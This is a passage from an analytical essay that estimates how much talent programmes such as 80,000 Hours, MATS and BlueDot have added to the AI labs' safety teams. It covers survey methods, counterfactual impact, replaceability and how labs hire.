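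The charity also sorts its placements by organisation, going back to 2018. But each lab's figure is a running total that covers every kind of role. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2019 and left two years later still counts, and so does someone who took a lab job in recruitment or finance. To work out how many of a lab's current safety staff the charity placed, one would have to subtract the people who have left or do other work, then add the placements that nobody reported.

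The charity's "other placements" include places on MATS, a fellowship. Suppose Hanna had found MATS on the job board instead of hearing about it from an adviser. 80,000 Hours would record a placement at MATS, and after the lab hired her, MATS would record an alumna at the lab. The job board's total for that lab would not include her, although the board had helped her get there. Someone who added the two organisations' totals for the whole field would count her twice.

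Most recent users of the board seem to be interested in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that since early 2025 roughly 88% of users have clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. Another 8% clicked only or mostly on other roles. Most of the newest placements are therefore probably related to AI, but the roles counted as relevant include policy and biosecurity. The board also had about 960,000 clicks in 2024, most of which won't have led to jobs.

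80,000 Hours' candidate searches involve far fewer people, and it can follow them more closely. From 2023 to its mid-2025 review, the charity carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements that it thought the search had some effect on, or about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases from 2025, it judged that the role would probably have stayed unfilled otherwise.

The service has since grown. De Santis wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, in the summer of 2026, that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the latest quarter. Those 40 overlap with the earlier 24, since both totals include the first half of 2025, and "helped place" may be a looser standard than requiring that a search made some difference. With so many organisations using the service, the three labs probably account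 for only a small part of either total. Even if 40 of these people had joined OpenAI's safety staff, they would make up only a fifth of the roughly 200 people Kolter described.

### From a share of alumni to a share of staff

Suppose MATS did announce that 10% of its fellows were on the safety teams of the three labs. It would be tempting to conclude that MATS had supplied a tenth of those teams, but the 10% is a share of fellows, not of staff. The two shares have the same people on top of the fraction and different totals underneath:

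- share of alumni at the labs = alumni on the safety teams ÷ all alumni
- share of staff who are alumni = alumni on the safety teams ÷ all safety staff

Ten per cent of 446 fellows is about 45 people. That would be just over half of the three teams if they had 85 technical safety staff, as McAleese estimated, or about a quarter if they had 170, the upper end of the correction one of his readers proposed.

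The two shares can also differ widely in the other direction. If a small programme trained 20 people and all of them joined the same safety team of 200, it could report that every graduate worked there, but they would make up only a tenth of the team.

The share of a programme's alumni who work on a safety team can rise while the share of that team who are alumni falls. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year. A hypothetical team of 40 might include 20 alumni of a programme that has trained 200 people. A year later the team has 120 members, 45 of them alumni, and the programme has trained 300 people. The share of alumni who work on the team has risen from 10% to 15%, while the share of the team who are alumni has fallen from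 50% to 37.5%. Combining a count of alumni from one year with a count of staff from another could therefore give a share that was never true. MATS's 2024 study is too old to combine with any estimate of the teams' present size.

Two of 80,000 Hours' figures start from employers, which is the right way to estimate a share of staff. In its survey of 91 organisations, 45 gave usable answers about their top candidates, and about 20.8% of those candidates had come through the job board. This is a share of strong applicants, not of people hired. It also pools all 45 organisations, so the share at any one lab could be much higher or close to zero. The organisations that answered may be the ones that found the board most useful.

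The other figure, reported by De Santis, is that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles in the charity's searches were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. Yet these employers were probably more likely than most to hire from effective altruism's networks, because they had asked an organisation close to it for help. Some of the hires missing from the database could, however, have had ties to other programmes.

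## What people say they would have done otherwise

Even a complete list of the MATS graduates on Anthropic's safety team would not show how many of them would have got there without MATS. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. Coefficient Giving has twice asked a few hundred people what shaped their careers, and 80,000 Hours has asked its users how likely they would have been to make the same move without its help. Many people say the programmes mattered to them, but it is much harder to work out from their answers how many would otherwise have done something else.

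### The funder's two surveys

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran the first survey in the autumn of 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to learn which efforts had brought people into longtermist work (work meant to protect humanity's long-term future) so it could make better grants.

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to answer its questions, and 217 replied. It found them by asking advisers to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good. As a rule of thumb, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Respondents received $200 for perhaps three hours of answering questions. Some worked on AI risk, others worked on preventing pandemics or building the EA movement, and a substantial number had not settled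 on a field.

Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had helped them to do more good than people of similar ability and background, such as their siblings or classmates, and then each picked the four most important items. The resulting 867 "top factors" included medical school and a generally altruistic mindset. About 38% were a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group, and another 11% were looser references to EA. These total 49%, but a few of the people named had no connection with EA, so Open Philanthropy put the EA-related share at about 45% to 50%.

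This is a share of answers, not of careers. If someone listed a student group, an essay on AI risk, her father and a talent for maths, two of her four answers would be EA-related, but that wouldn't mean she had a 50% chance of ending up in another field without EA.

A later part of the questionnaire named 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places, and asked how each had affected the respondent. Open Philanthropy turned the replies into "impact points". An influence earned 1 point if it had slightly helped someone, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and it lost the same amounts for hindering them. If a respondent ticked two boxes for the same influence, the analysts took the average. They then worked out each influence's share of all the points:

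- share of points = points for this influence ÷ points for all influences

The highest-scoring influences got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, but none got more than 10% of the total. The scale reflects a judgement that helping ten people slightly counts as much as helping one person a lot.

Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version. It multiplied each respondent's points by a weight based on a rough guess, made with its advisers, at how much good that person's career would do. If a respondent with a weight of 100 said that an organisation had helped a lot, that answer would add 1,000 weighted points, as many as the same answer from 20 people with a weight of 5.

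Weighting raised OpenAI's score substantially because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they could do. (The survey took place before the departures from OpenAI that led to the founding of Anthropic.) Those employees may well have been right, but they were describing what happened after they got the job. OpenAI's high score is therefore no evidence that it had drawn many people into the field, and it doesn't show who had drawn its own staff there.

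Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's grants to talent programmes, has published results from a similar survey in 2023. The 329 respondents named their top four influences without seeing a list, and 60% of them included a programme or organisation that her team was funding.

| Influence | People who named it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---:|---:|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
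| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

The 45% to 50% from 2020 is a share of answers and covers anything related to EA, including books and friends, whereas the 60% from 2023 is a share of people and covers only what the funder was paying for. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the programmes had become more important. If everyone gave four answers, and each person in the 60% named one funded programme, those programmes would account for only 15% of the answers.

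MATS's 2% is low partly because many respondents had chosen their careers before it existed. MATS has grown a great deal since the survey, so the figure would probably be higher now, especially among recent recruits to the labs.

Neither survey gives a figure for lab staff. The 2023 respondents included employees of AI labs, policy workers, people who run talent programmes and promising people at the start of their careers. If, for example, 30 of the 329 respondents worked on the labs' safety teams, the group of about 197 who named a funded programme could have included all of those 30 or none of them.

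### Important influences that changed nothing

An influence can be important to someone without changing where they end up. Hanna might name her student group, her friend's book, the call with 80,000 Hours and MATS as her top four influences, even if she could have ended up in the same place without any one of them.

An influence can also be decisive without seeming important. A classmate's reminder about a deadline could have been the only reason Hanna applied to MATS in time, but she would be unlikely to mention it if asked which influences on her life were important.

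Open Philanthropy recognised this difficulty in its 2020 questionnaire. It told respondents not to worry about counterfactuals while they listed their influences, because a later question covered whether something else could have had a similar effect. But none of the four measures of influence it published takes account of the answers to that question. Even the comparison with siblings and classmates doesn't show what someone would have done otherwise, because Hanna may have been more interested in AI than her brother long before she met anyone from EA.

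One of the people Bergal quotes, who has also worked as a grantmaker, received a career grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship in AI governance. This person calls both very important but also writes, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". The programmes contributed by making this person useful much sooner. A survey of influences would not distinguish this person from someone who would otherwise have chosen an unrelated career.

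Another of Bergal's examples, Gabe, now works at OpenAI. He received a book on existential risk when he arrived at Harvard, joined a weekly dinner discussion, and went to a long workshop and then a bootcamp on interpretability, where he met people in the field. He later applied for an internship at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, ran Harvard's AI safety group, and applied to labs. Several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI. This whole series of programmes and friendships plausibly made the difference, but it is very hard to say which parts he could have done without.

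### Career moves with a 30% chance

80,000 Hours has spent years trying to count the careers it changes, and it has been open about its mistakes. An early definition of a "significant plan change" counted users who became 20% more or less confident in a career option. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* gives several reasons for dropping this, including that it "confused causation with attribution". The replacement depended on whether users believed the charity had increased their impact, so users still had to judge causation.

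80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people the charity had counted among its most impressive successes of 2018. When she asked in more detail what would have happened otherwise, some of them gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the charity had overstated its effect on the cases it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then reviewed its records and found that five of its highest-rated cases no longer met its standard.

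Cotra's factor of two is valuable because few people have checked such claims by questioning the same users again, but it may not apply to ordinary cases. A charity that picks its most impressive successes will tend to pick ones where someone has exaggerated its role, so rechecking them should usually lower the estimate.

In response, 80,000 Hours introduced two measures in 2019. Staff investigate a small number of "top plan changes" in depth. A "criteria-based plan change" is quicker to identify. The person must have taken a different job or graduate course, and there must be at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reports 188 criteria-based changes and a net 11 new top plan changes for 2020.

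In the charity's 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the charity had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the 30% test. Staff went through the replies and judged 19 cases to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive.

The expected number of moves that 80,000 Hours caused is the sum of each person's chance that the charity caused their move. If all 266 people were exactly at the 30% threshold, that sum would be about 80. It would be 133 if the average chance was 50%, and 266 if every chance was 100%. So the survey supports a figure of at least 80, provided that people judged their own chances correctly. If their estimates were twice as high as they should have been, the minimum falls to 40.

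A person who just meets the test has a 70% chance of having made the same move anyway, so 266 can't be read as the number of careers 80,000 Hours changed. The figures 80 and 266 also aren't the minimum and maximum for the charity's whole effect, because the test excludes everyone who had less than a 30% chance of moving because of the charity. A thousand readers who each had a 10% chance would add 100 moves to the expected total, but none would appear in the count. The survey also misses users who never replied.

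A plan change can also leave someone in the same field. If an engineer with offers from the safety teams at both Anthropic and DeepMind chose DeepMind because of an adviser's comment, that could count as a plan change, but it would add nobody to the field. The 266 moves cover all the problems that 80,000 Hours works on, so the number of people it brought into AI safety must be smaller, and the number on the labs' safety teams much smaller still.

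The figures also cannot show what proportion of its users 80,000 Hours influences. The charity advertised the survey widely, but it also wrote directly to people it had advised, people it knew it had helped into a job, and people who had previously reported plan changes. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to find success stories, but it over-represents them among the replies.

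### Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda

Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind are probably the best-known lab researchers whose stories 80,000 Hours publishes. The charity chose which stories to tell, and it tells both of these in the third person. When it collected 15 such cases for a grant application in 2013, it looked for the more impressive ones among people it knew, though it let the people described correct any exaggeration.

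According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, Perez was studying computer science when he found the charity's page on the world's most pressing problems. He read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, spoke to an adviser, and took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He later considered leaving to start a robotics company with a friend, but after a last-minute call with an adviser, he decided to get more research experience and do a doctorate. He joined Anthropic in 2022.

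The website may have mattered more than the call about the robotics company. Perez was already planning a doctorate, and the company would have postponed it. Without the call, he might have spent two years on a start-up and then gone back to research, or he might have stayed in robotics for good. His interest in AI safety began with the website. He was on his way to a leading AI institute, so he would probably have heard about the risks of AI before long anyway, but he might have been less open to the argument once he had a research career in something else.

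Nanda needed less persuading. At the end of his maths degree at Cambridge, he was choosing between quantitative finance and a master's, but 80,000 Hours says he had been reading about the dangers of AI for years. He wanted to help but did not know how, or whether he wanted to make a career of it. A call with the charity made AI safety feel like a real option, and its staff introduced him to researchers and helped him find an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also interned at DeepMind and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, then worked for a few months at Anthropic and for a time independently before joining DeepMind in 2022.

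Nanda writes on his website that he interned at two trading firms, decided that finance "wasn't for me", and took the year after graduating to explore AI safety, which makes finance look like a less likely alternative. The charity says he had enjoyed those internships a lot. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different answers about what he would have done without the call. Given his years of reading, the most likely alternative may have been a master's followed by a later move into AI safety.

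A delay could still have made a large difference. When Wiblin asked Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast how he had achieved so much by 26, Nanda said it was "mostly luck". He had entered interpretability when the field was tiny and growing fast, so he quickly became one of its more experienced people. He came to run DeepMind's interpretability team because its leader stepped down a few months after he arrived. If he had started two years later, someone else would probably have been in charge.

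However, a head start is easy to overvalue. 80,000 Hours admits that its past estimates of the benefit of speeding up someone's move did not properly allow for the skills and experience the person would have gained in the meantime. If Nanda had done a master's first, he would have arrived later but with another year of training. Whether the earlier start was worth more depends on how fast the field was changing, and in his case it was changing very fast.

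These two stories make it plausible that 80,000 Hours changed when, and perhaps whether, two influential researchers joined the labs. They can't show how common such cases are, because a charity that has advised thousands of people could find a few striking stories even if most of its calls changed nothing.

### BlueDot's 10%

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact's online courses on AI safety have reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. It argues that even if the courses made each of those people only "around 10% more likely" to join, BlueDot would in effect be responsible for nearly 100 careers.

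The article gives no source for the 10%. The wording suggests the figure is a deliberately cautious illustration, but a footnote calls 100 careers "a reasonable approximation". The footnote lists some complications, such as alumni who will find jobs later or leave the field, but does not explain how anyone could know the 10%.

The calculation depends on what share of the 1,000 would not be in the field without the courses. This share is the difference between the chance that a student joins the field after the course and the chance that the same student would have joined anyway, divided by the first chance. About 14% of BlueDot's students have joined (1,000 out of 7,000). If 13% would have joined anyway, the courses made them 10% more likely to join, and about 90 of the 1,000 careers are due to BlueDot. But "10% more likely" could also mean ten percentage points, in which case only about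 4% would have joined anyway and 700 of the careers are due to BlueDot.

The true share may be low. People who sign up for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and many would have gone on reading or applied to another programme. Some may have had a job in the field before they took the course. In the 2023 survey, only five of the 329 respondents named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot later ran, among their top four influences. But the courses were still fairly new in 2023, and a course can slightly raise many people's chances of working in the field without being a main influence on any of them.

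The figure of nearly 1,000 alumni also needs checking. According to the same article, "over a thousand" people were working full-time on reducing risks from AI in 2025. The field has grown since, but the alumni would still be a very large part of it. Either most people in AI safety have taken a BlueDot course, or BlueDot counts a wider range of jobs than the article does. In the second case, fewer of its alumni are likely to be on the labs' safety teams.

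Working at BlueDot could be worthwhile even if the 10% is several times too high. BlueDot has seven staff. If each of them would otherwise have had one career in AI safety, the courses would need to add only seven careers to replace theirs, or 0.7% of the 1,000. But any error in the 10% produces a proportional error in an estimate of how many people BlueDot has added to the labs.

### Reasons to distrust the answers

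Rose accepts that the 2020 survey is "primarily data about success stories". It includes very few people who started towards this work and turned back, and nobody whom EA put off entirely. Leaving them out affects even estimates of the programmes' benefits. Suppose a university has 1,000 students who might go into AI safety. Half join the EA group, and 50 members and 50 non-members later enter the field. Half of those who enter could name the group as an influence, although members were no more likely to enter than non-members. Measuring the group's effect also requires knowing how many of the students who did not enter the field were members.

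Rose defends the survey by arguing that such promising people are rare, that it reached a substantial fraction of them, and that the funder treats the results as one kind of evidence among many. That defence is reasonable if the results are used to decide which programmes deserve a closer look. But the high response rate doesn't make up for the absence of people who were never invited to take the survey.

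Respondents also knew that the survey came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in many of their fields, and their answers were not anonymous to it. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on questions that listed organisations, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name influences unprompted. The analysts advised readers to mostly ignore its high rankings, partly because respondents knew who was asking and partly because some may have been crediting it for programmes it funded. The analysts had urged respondents to criticise freely, even on a gut feeling, but they admit that respondents' knowledge that the survey was about EA may have affected answers even to the open questions.

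Gratitude can distort people's answers even when they have no wish to please a funder. The analysts suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them were instead saying whether they liked it. The staff member who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours similarly said that people interviewed for the charity's in-depth case studies may give the answer they think is wanted, because its own staff usually ask the questions. An interviewer with no connection to the programme would be better placed to ask.

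Memory is a further problem, because most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018 and people were often recalling events from several years before. Their answers were sometimes inconsistent even within the same questionnaire. The analysts looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named an organisation, text or group among their top factors, but later ranked it below one they had not named. To address this, the analysts gave equal weight to four different measures. Averaging can reduce random errors, but it can't remove an error that all four measures share, such as a tendency to remember a life as a neat series of turning points.

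People can also give the programmes too little credit. Someone whose roommate talked them into AI safety will name the roommate, and may not know that a grant paid for the retreat where the roommate first heard the argument. Others may prefer to think they would have come to AI safety on their own. People who say they would have entered the field another way usually assume that all the other programmes would still exist.

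Cotra's interviews are the best evidence on whether people overstate or understate the role of a single programme, and they suggest that people overstate it. It is much less clear whether people overstate or understate the role of all the programmes together.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed

A better method is to compare people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Comparing all MATS fellows with everyone MATS rejected would be unfair, because MATS tries to choose the strongest applicants, who would have done better anyway. If MATS had room for 100 fellows and ranked its applicants, those ranked 81 to 100 would probably be much like those ranked 101 to 120. A researcher could look up both groups two years later, using public profiles so that the result did not depend on who answered a survey.

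Suppose 80% of those who narrowly got into MATS were working in AI safety, compared with 65% of those who narrowly missed. The 15-point difference would estimate the effect of a place. Dividing 15 by 80 gives about 19%, the share of those fellows now in the field who would not have been there without a place. 80,000 Hours had to assume a value for this share in BlueDot's case.

Choosing at random among the borderline applicants would be better still, because those accepted would then be no stronger on average than those rejected. If mentors choose their own fellows and there is no single ranking, a researcher could compare the people on each mentor's shortlist.

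The smaller the effect, the more people a study needs to detect it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%, a study needs about 80 people in each group, which MATS could reach by combining several rounds. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% in the share who join a lab's safety team would take more than 400 in each group. For BlueDot, the cautious assumption is an increase from 13% to 14.3%. Detecting that would take about 11,000 in each group, which is more students than its courses have reached, so even a well-designed experiment would probably miss an effect that small.

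80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, so it has plenty of people to compare. It sent its 2022 user survey to people it had advised and to one group of applicants it had turned down. Comparing the two groups' careers would be more informative than asking the people it advised how much the call had helped, as long as the comparison included only applicants who were narrowly accepted or rejected.

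Rejected applicants may still enter the field by another route, however. Kidd applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations before he joined the pilot programme of MATS, which he now helps to run. Someone who just misses a place at MATS may get into another fellowship or reapply successfully. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which could be a small difference even if the programmes as a group had a large effect. Rejection might also discourage some people who would have carried on if they had never applied, which would make MATS look more effective than it is.

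The result would also apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff. MATS might make less difference to the strongest applicants than to borderline fellows if the strongest would have reached a lab anyway, or more if they had the best offers from other industries.

MATS fellows and applicants who just missed a place may also compete for the same jobs. If a lab has one vacancy and hires a fellow instead of one of those applicants, comparing the two groups will show one more fellow and one fewer rejected applicant working in the field. But the lab's team is the same size as it would have been without MATS.

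## Whether someone else would have taken the job

Suppose that Hanna went through MATS and took the only vacancy on a lab's alignment team, and that without MATS she would now be at a hedge fund. The lab's second choice was Tom, a physicist with no tie to any talent programme. Hanna produces 100 units of useful safety research a year, and Tom would have produced 80. MATS has brought a new researcher into the field, but the team's output is only 20 units a year higher than it would have been with Tom.

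The effect on the whole field also depends on what Tom does next:

- effect on the field = (Hanna's work − Tom's work at the lab) + (Tom's work elsewhere − the work of anyone he displaces there)

| What Tom does instead | Gain at the lab | Gain elsewhere | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goes into finance | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Does work worth 60 at a nonprofit, displacing someone worth 50 who leaves the field | 20 | 10 | 30 |
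| Does work worth 60 at a nonprofit that would otherwise have hired nobody | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The lab's team gains 20 units in every case, so a funder interested in the whole field could value Hanna's place four times as highly as someone interested only in the lab. Tom's next job could also do harm, since he might join a capabilities team if he mainly wanted to work at a lab. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that someone who takes a contested job may mostly be advancing the aims of the people they displace.

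80,000 Hours helped to popularise this reasoning but later thought it had oversimplified it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) still accepts the basic argument, but admits that the charity had sometimes suggested that people's direct effect in a job was close to zero. The charity apologised because this may have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It pointed out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or that the top candidate may be much better than the next.

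A reader later applied the original argument to 80,000 Hours' own results. Some of the charity's most highly rated plan changes involved people joining EA organisations, and the reader asked why it didn't count only their improvement over the next-best candidate. 80,000 Hours replied that these employers were short of talent, and that a 2017 survey showed they valued extra staff highly even after allowing for replaceability. The reader answered that uncertainty about replaceability was no reason to leave it out of the model. That seems right, and the charity's reply depends on how accurately employers can guess what a hire is worth.

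### The supply of applicants

Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution at the start of 2026 that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000 a year, and that safety staff there take no pay cut. He said research scientists at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, earn roughly $100,000 to $170,000. At those salaries, a lab is less likely than a nonprofit to run out of candidates.

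Fellowships have plenty of applicants too. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, compared with 878 to 1,454 for each of the previous four programmes. About 600 people reached the final stage, of whom about 120 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list (MATS, 2026).

Many of those 63 were probably as good as many of the 120. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not who did well. However, mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so these figures don't show how well an application separates a strong candidate from a very weak one.

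This makes individual fellows look replaceable, but not necessarily MATS. Without MATS, the lab would have had to choose among people with less training, and most of the 2,210 applicants may have been far below the lab's standard.

The labs' own recruitment schemes are better evidence that they could manage without MATS. Anthropic planned to start its Fellows Program in March 2025 with 10 to 15 people, and by its latest call for applications it had taken more than 200. Fellows spend four months on a safety project, with a mentor from the company and about $15,000 a month for computing. They don't need a doctorate, published papers or previous experience in machine learning.

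Anthropic says over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full-time to work on AI safety. In an earlier job notice, it said over 40% had received a full-time offer. Both figures could be right if some fellows declined their offers, although the figures may also cover different cohorts. If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be 70 people, compared with the 40 technical safety staff McAleese estimated for Anthropic in September 2025. The real number may be lower, because the 200 may include people still on the programme.

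Anthropic can train and recruit safety researchers on a large scale through its fellowship, but it doesn't say how many fellows had already been through MATS, taken a BlueDot course or spoken to 80,000 Hours. It started the fellowship partly because many talented people were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. If talent programmes created much of that interest, Anthropic would have had fewer candidates without them.

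Labs could fill some safety jobs with people they already employ. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that labs rely heavily on their existing engineers to build safety methods into their products. These jobs require years of software experience and familiarity with the company's systems, so a recent fellow is unlikely to get one. If a lab couldn't hire that fellow, it could move an engineer from another team.

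### The gap between first and second choice

The most direct figures on how much better a first choice is come from EA organisations. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, a research organisation questioned 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders. It asked how much money would make up for having to hire their second choice, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty. These were the average answers:

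| | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---:|---:|
| First choice compared with second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post compared with leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First figure as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

By these averages, the second choice would be worth about two-thirds as much as the first. If the same were true at the lab, Tom's work would be worth about 67 units to Hanna's 100. Rethink Priorities also found that the median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which may be close to the cost of employing them, so some employers might prefer to leave the post empty.

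These figures are unreliable even for EA organisations. The answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. Employers have also worked with their first choice, but usually have to guess how the runner-up would have done. In the EA Forum discussion *If you lose your top choice due to insufficient salary*, someone who mostly hires operations staff describes choosing fairly arbitrarily between several good candidates for non-senior posts. A third is probably too high for many junior jobs at the labs, where the pool of candidates is larger.

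For the talent programmes as a whole, however, comparing first and second choices can make the effect look too small. Suppose a lab hires the top 20 people on a ranked list, where the best is worth 100 units and each of the others is worth one unit less than the person above. Every second person on the list, starting with the runner-up, came through a talent programme and would otherwise have stayed out of the field. If one of the ten graduates hired had never entered the field, the lab would have hired the 21st candidate instead and lost 10 units on average. Repeating this calculation separately for each graduate gives a total loss of 100 units. But if none of the programmes had existed, the lab would have had to go down to the 39th candidate to fill all 20 places, and would have lost 190 units.

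### The shortage of supervisors

Kidd says hiring managers tell MATS that they have money and clearly need staff, but that candidates don't meet their standard. This can be true even when thousands of people apply. The late-2025 interviews suggest that technical organisations have many talented junior researchers to choose from but too few senior people to supervise them. These organisations therefore look for recruits who can work with little guidance and, preferably, set their own research agenda.

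MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and its interviewees came from nonprofits, think tanks and government as well as labs. It also has an interest in showing that the field needs more training. But Kidd's examples suggest that the labs have the same problem. He said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and he believed one person in Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18.

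A shortage of supervisors makes most junior recruits easier to replace. If a team can supervise only five newcomers, a sixth good candidate does not make it any bigger. Someone who can lead others is much harder to replace, because they let the team hire more people. If each leader can supervise ten people, a programme that supplies one extra leader could allow the team to grow by eleven, provided the lab has the money and the candidates.

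The programmes' effect on the labs may therefore come mostly from a few people who now run teams, such as Perez at Anthropic. Few MATS fellows are ready to run a team when they finish. Their median age is 27, and about a fifth have no bachelor's degree yet. But fellows from the early cohorts have had several years to move up, so a study of new recruits alone would miss the former fellows who are hardest to replace.

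### Lab staff as MATS mentors

Many MATS mentors also help to staff the labs. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups that would work with its 120 fellows, and MATS is advertising mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for summer 2027. Kidd says MATS tries to offer mentors something like a selection service. Neel Nanda, for example, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small interpretability project and show him the results.

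The fellowship then gives the mentor about twelve weeks to see how the person works. Employers told MATS that they learn more from having worked with someone, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from interviews, qualifications or even publications. MATS is therefore partly a recruiting channel for the labs, although the labs pay for very little of it. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow housing, food, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing.

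If the labs would otherwise have run similar trials themselves, MATS has less effect on their teams than its list of graduates suggests. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so at least one lab is willing to do this. But supervising fellows takes up scarce senior staff time, and without MATS a lab would also have to find the applicants, house them and manage the programme.

MATS can also improve a team without bringing anyone new into the field. Suppose that Hanna and Tom would both have applied to the lab anyway, and that interviews pick the better candidate 60% of the time. The lab can expect 92 units from the person it hires. If working with both for twelve weeks raised its success rate to 90%, it could expect 98. Asking Hanna in a survey whether she would have entered the field without MATS would not reveal this six-unit gain.

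Real trials may be less informative. Some employers said three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Relying on mentors' recommendations can also make outsiders look worse than they are. Tom may be as good as Hanna, but if nobody at the lab has worked with him, the lab would see a large gap between them, much of it because it knows less about him.

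### Bigger teams or better ones

So far we have assumed that the lab has a fixed number of vacancies, but it might create a post for an exceptional candidate. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many jobs are created when one more person joins the supply of workers. The answer is close to zero if the number of posts is fixed, and close to one if an employer hires everyone above a certain standard, which economists and EA writers call threshold hiring.

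Most labour markets are somewhere in between. An extra worker pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for different jobs. In the simplest model:

- extra jobs = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when wages change by 1%, ignoring the sign. The elasticity of supply is the equivalent change in the number of people willing to work. If the two are equal, an extra worker raises total employment by half a job.

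In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example of threshold hiring, because it expands as fast as it can find qualified people. One reader replied that the threshold would rise as more good people entered the industry, which would cancel part of the effect. Another, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, suggested that an extra worker in an ordinary market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. These are theoretical estimates, and nobody appears to have measured the figure for safety teams.

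Anthropic's alignment science team, which Kidd said was tripling every year, looks like a threshold hirer. Google DeepMind says its safety team wants to "hire excellent people and then adapt the team" to them, which also sounds like threshold hiring, but that it now has less freedom to do this because the team has taken on more continuing duties. Wiblin reported from his interview with Rohin Shah that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Some large organisations also told MATS that headcount limits had stopped them growing when they clearly had room for more people. An extra candidate is probably more likely to enlarge Anthropic's team than DeepMind's.

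The size of the team matters a great deal to the estimate. Let *p* be the chance that a programme graduate fills an extra post, and *g* the gap between that graduate and the next candidate, as a share of the graduate's work. The expected gain, as a share of that work, is:

- gain = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*

If the runner-up for a post would have been a third less productive than the graduate who got it, the graduate adds 33% of a researcher's work when the number of posts is fixed, 67% when there is an even chance of an extra post, and 100% when an extra post is certain. If the runner-up would have been only a tenth less productive, the figures are 10%, 55% and 100%. Thirty graduates on a lab's safety team could therefore add the equivalent of three to thirty researchers, even if none of them would have entered the field without a programme.

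The labs could narrow this range by looking at what happened when people turned down their offers. They know whether each post stayed empty, how long it took to fill, and how the person they eventually hired performed. They could also check whether the runner-up joined later. In an earlier hiring notice, Google DeepMind said it expected to keep using the applications for further hiring that year. If Tom could have filled Hanna's job but joined the same team six months after her anyway, hiring her still enlarged the team.

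### When AI agents do part of the research

A lab's next-best alternative to a junior researcher may soon be an AI agent. If the lab can get most of Hanna's output by paying for more computing power, she is replaceable even if no one like Tom would have taken the job. In late 2025, the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They found that experienced engineers used AI tools better because they noticed badly designed code that junior engineers often accepted.

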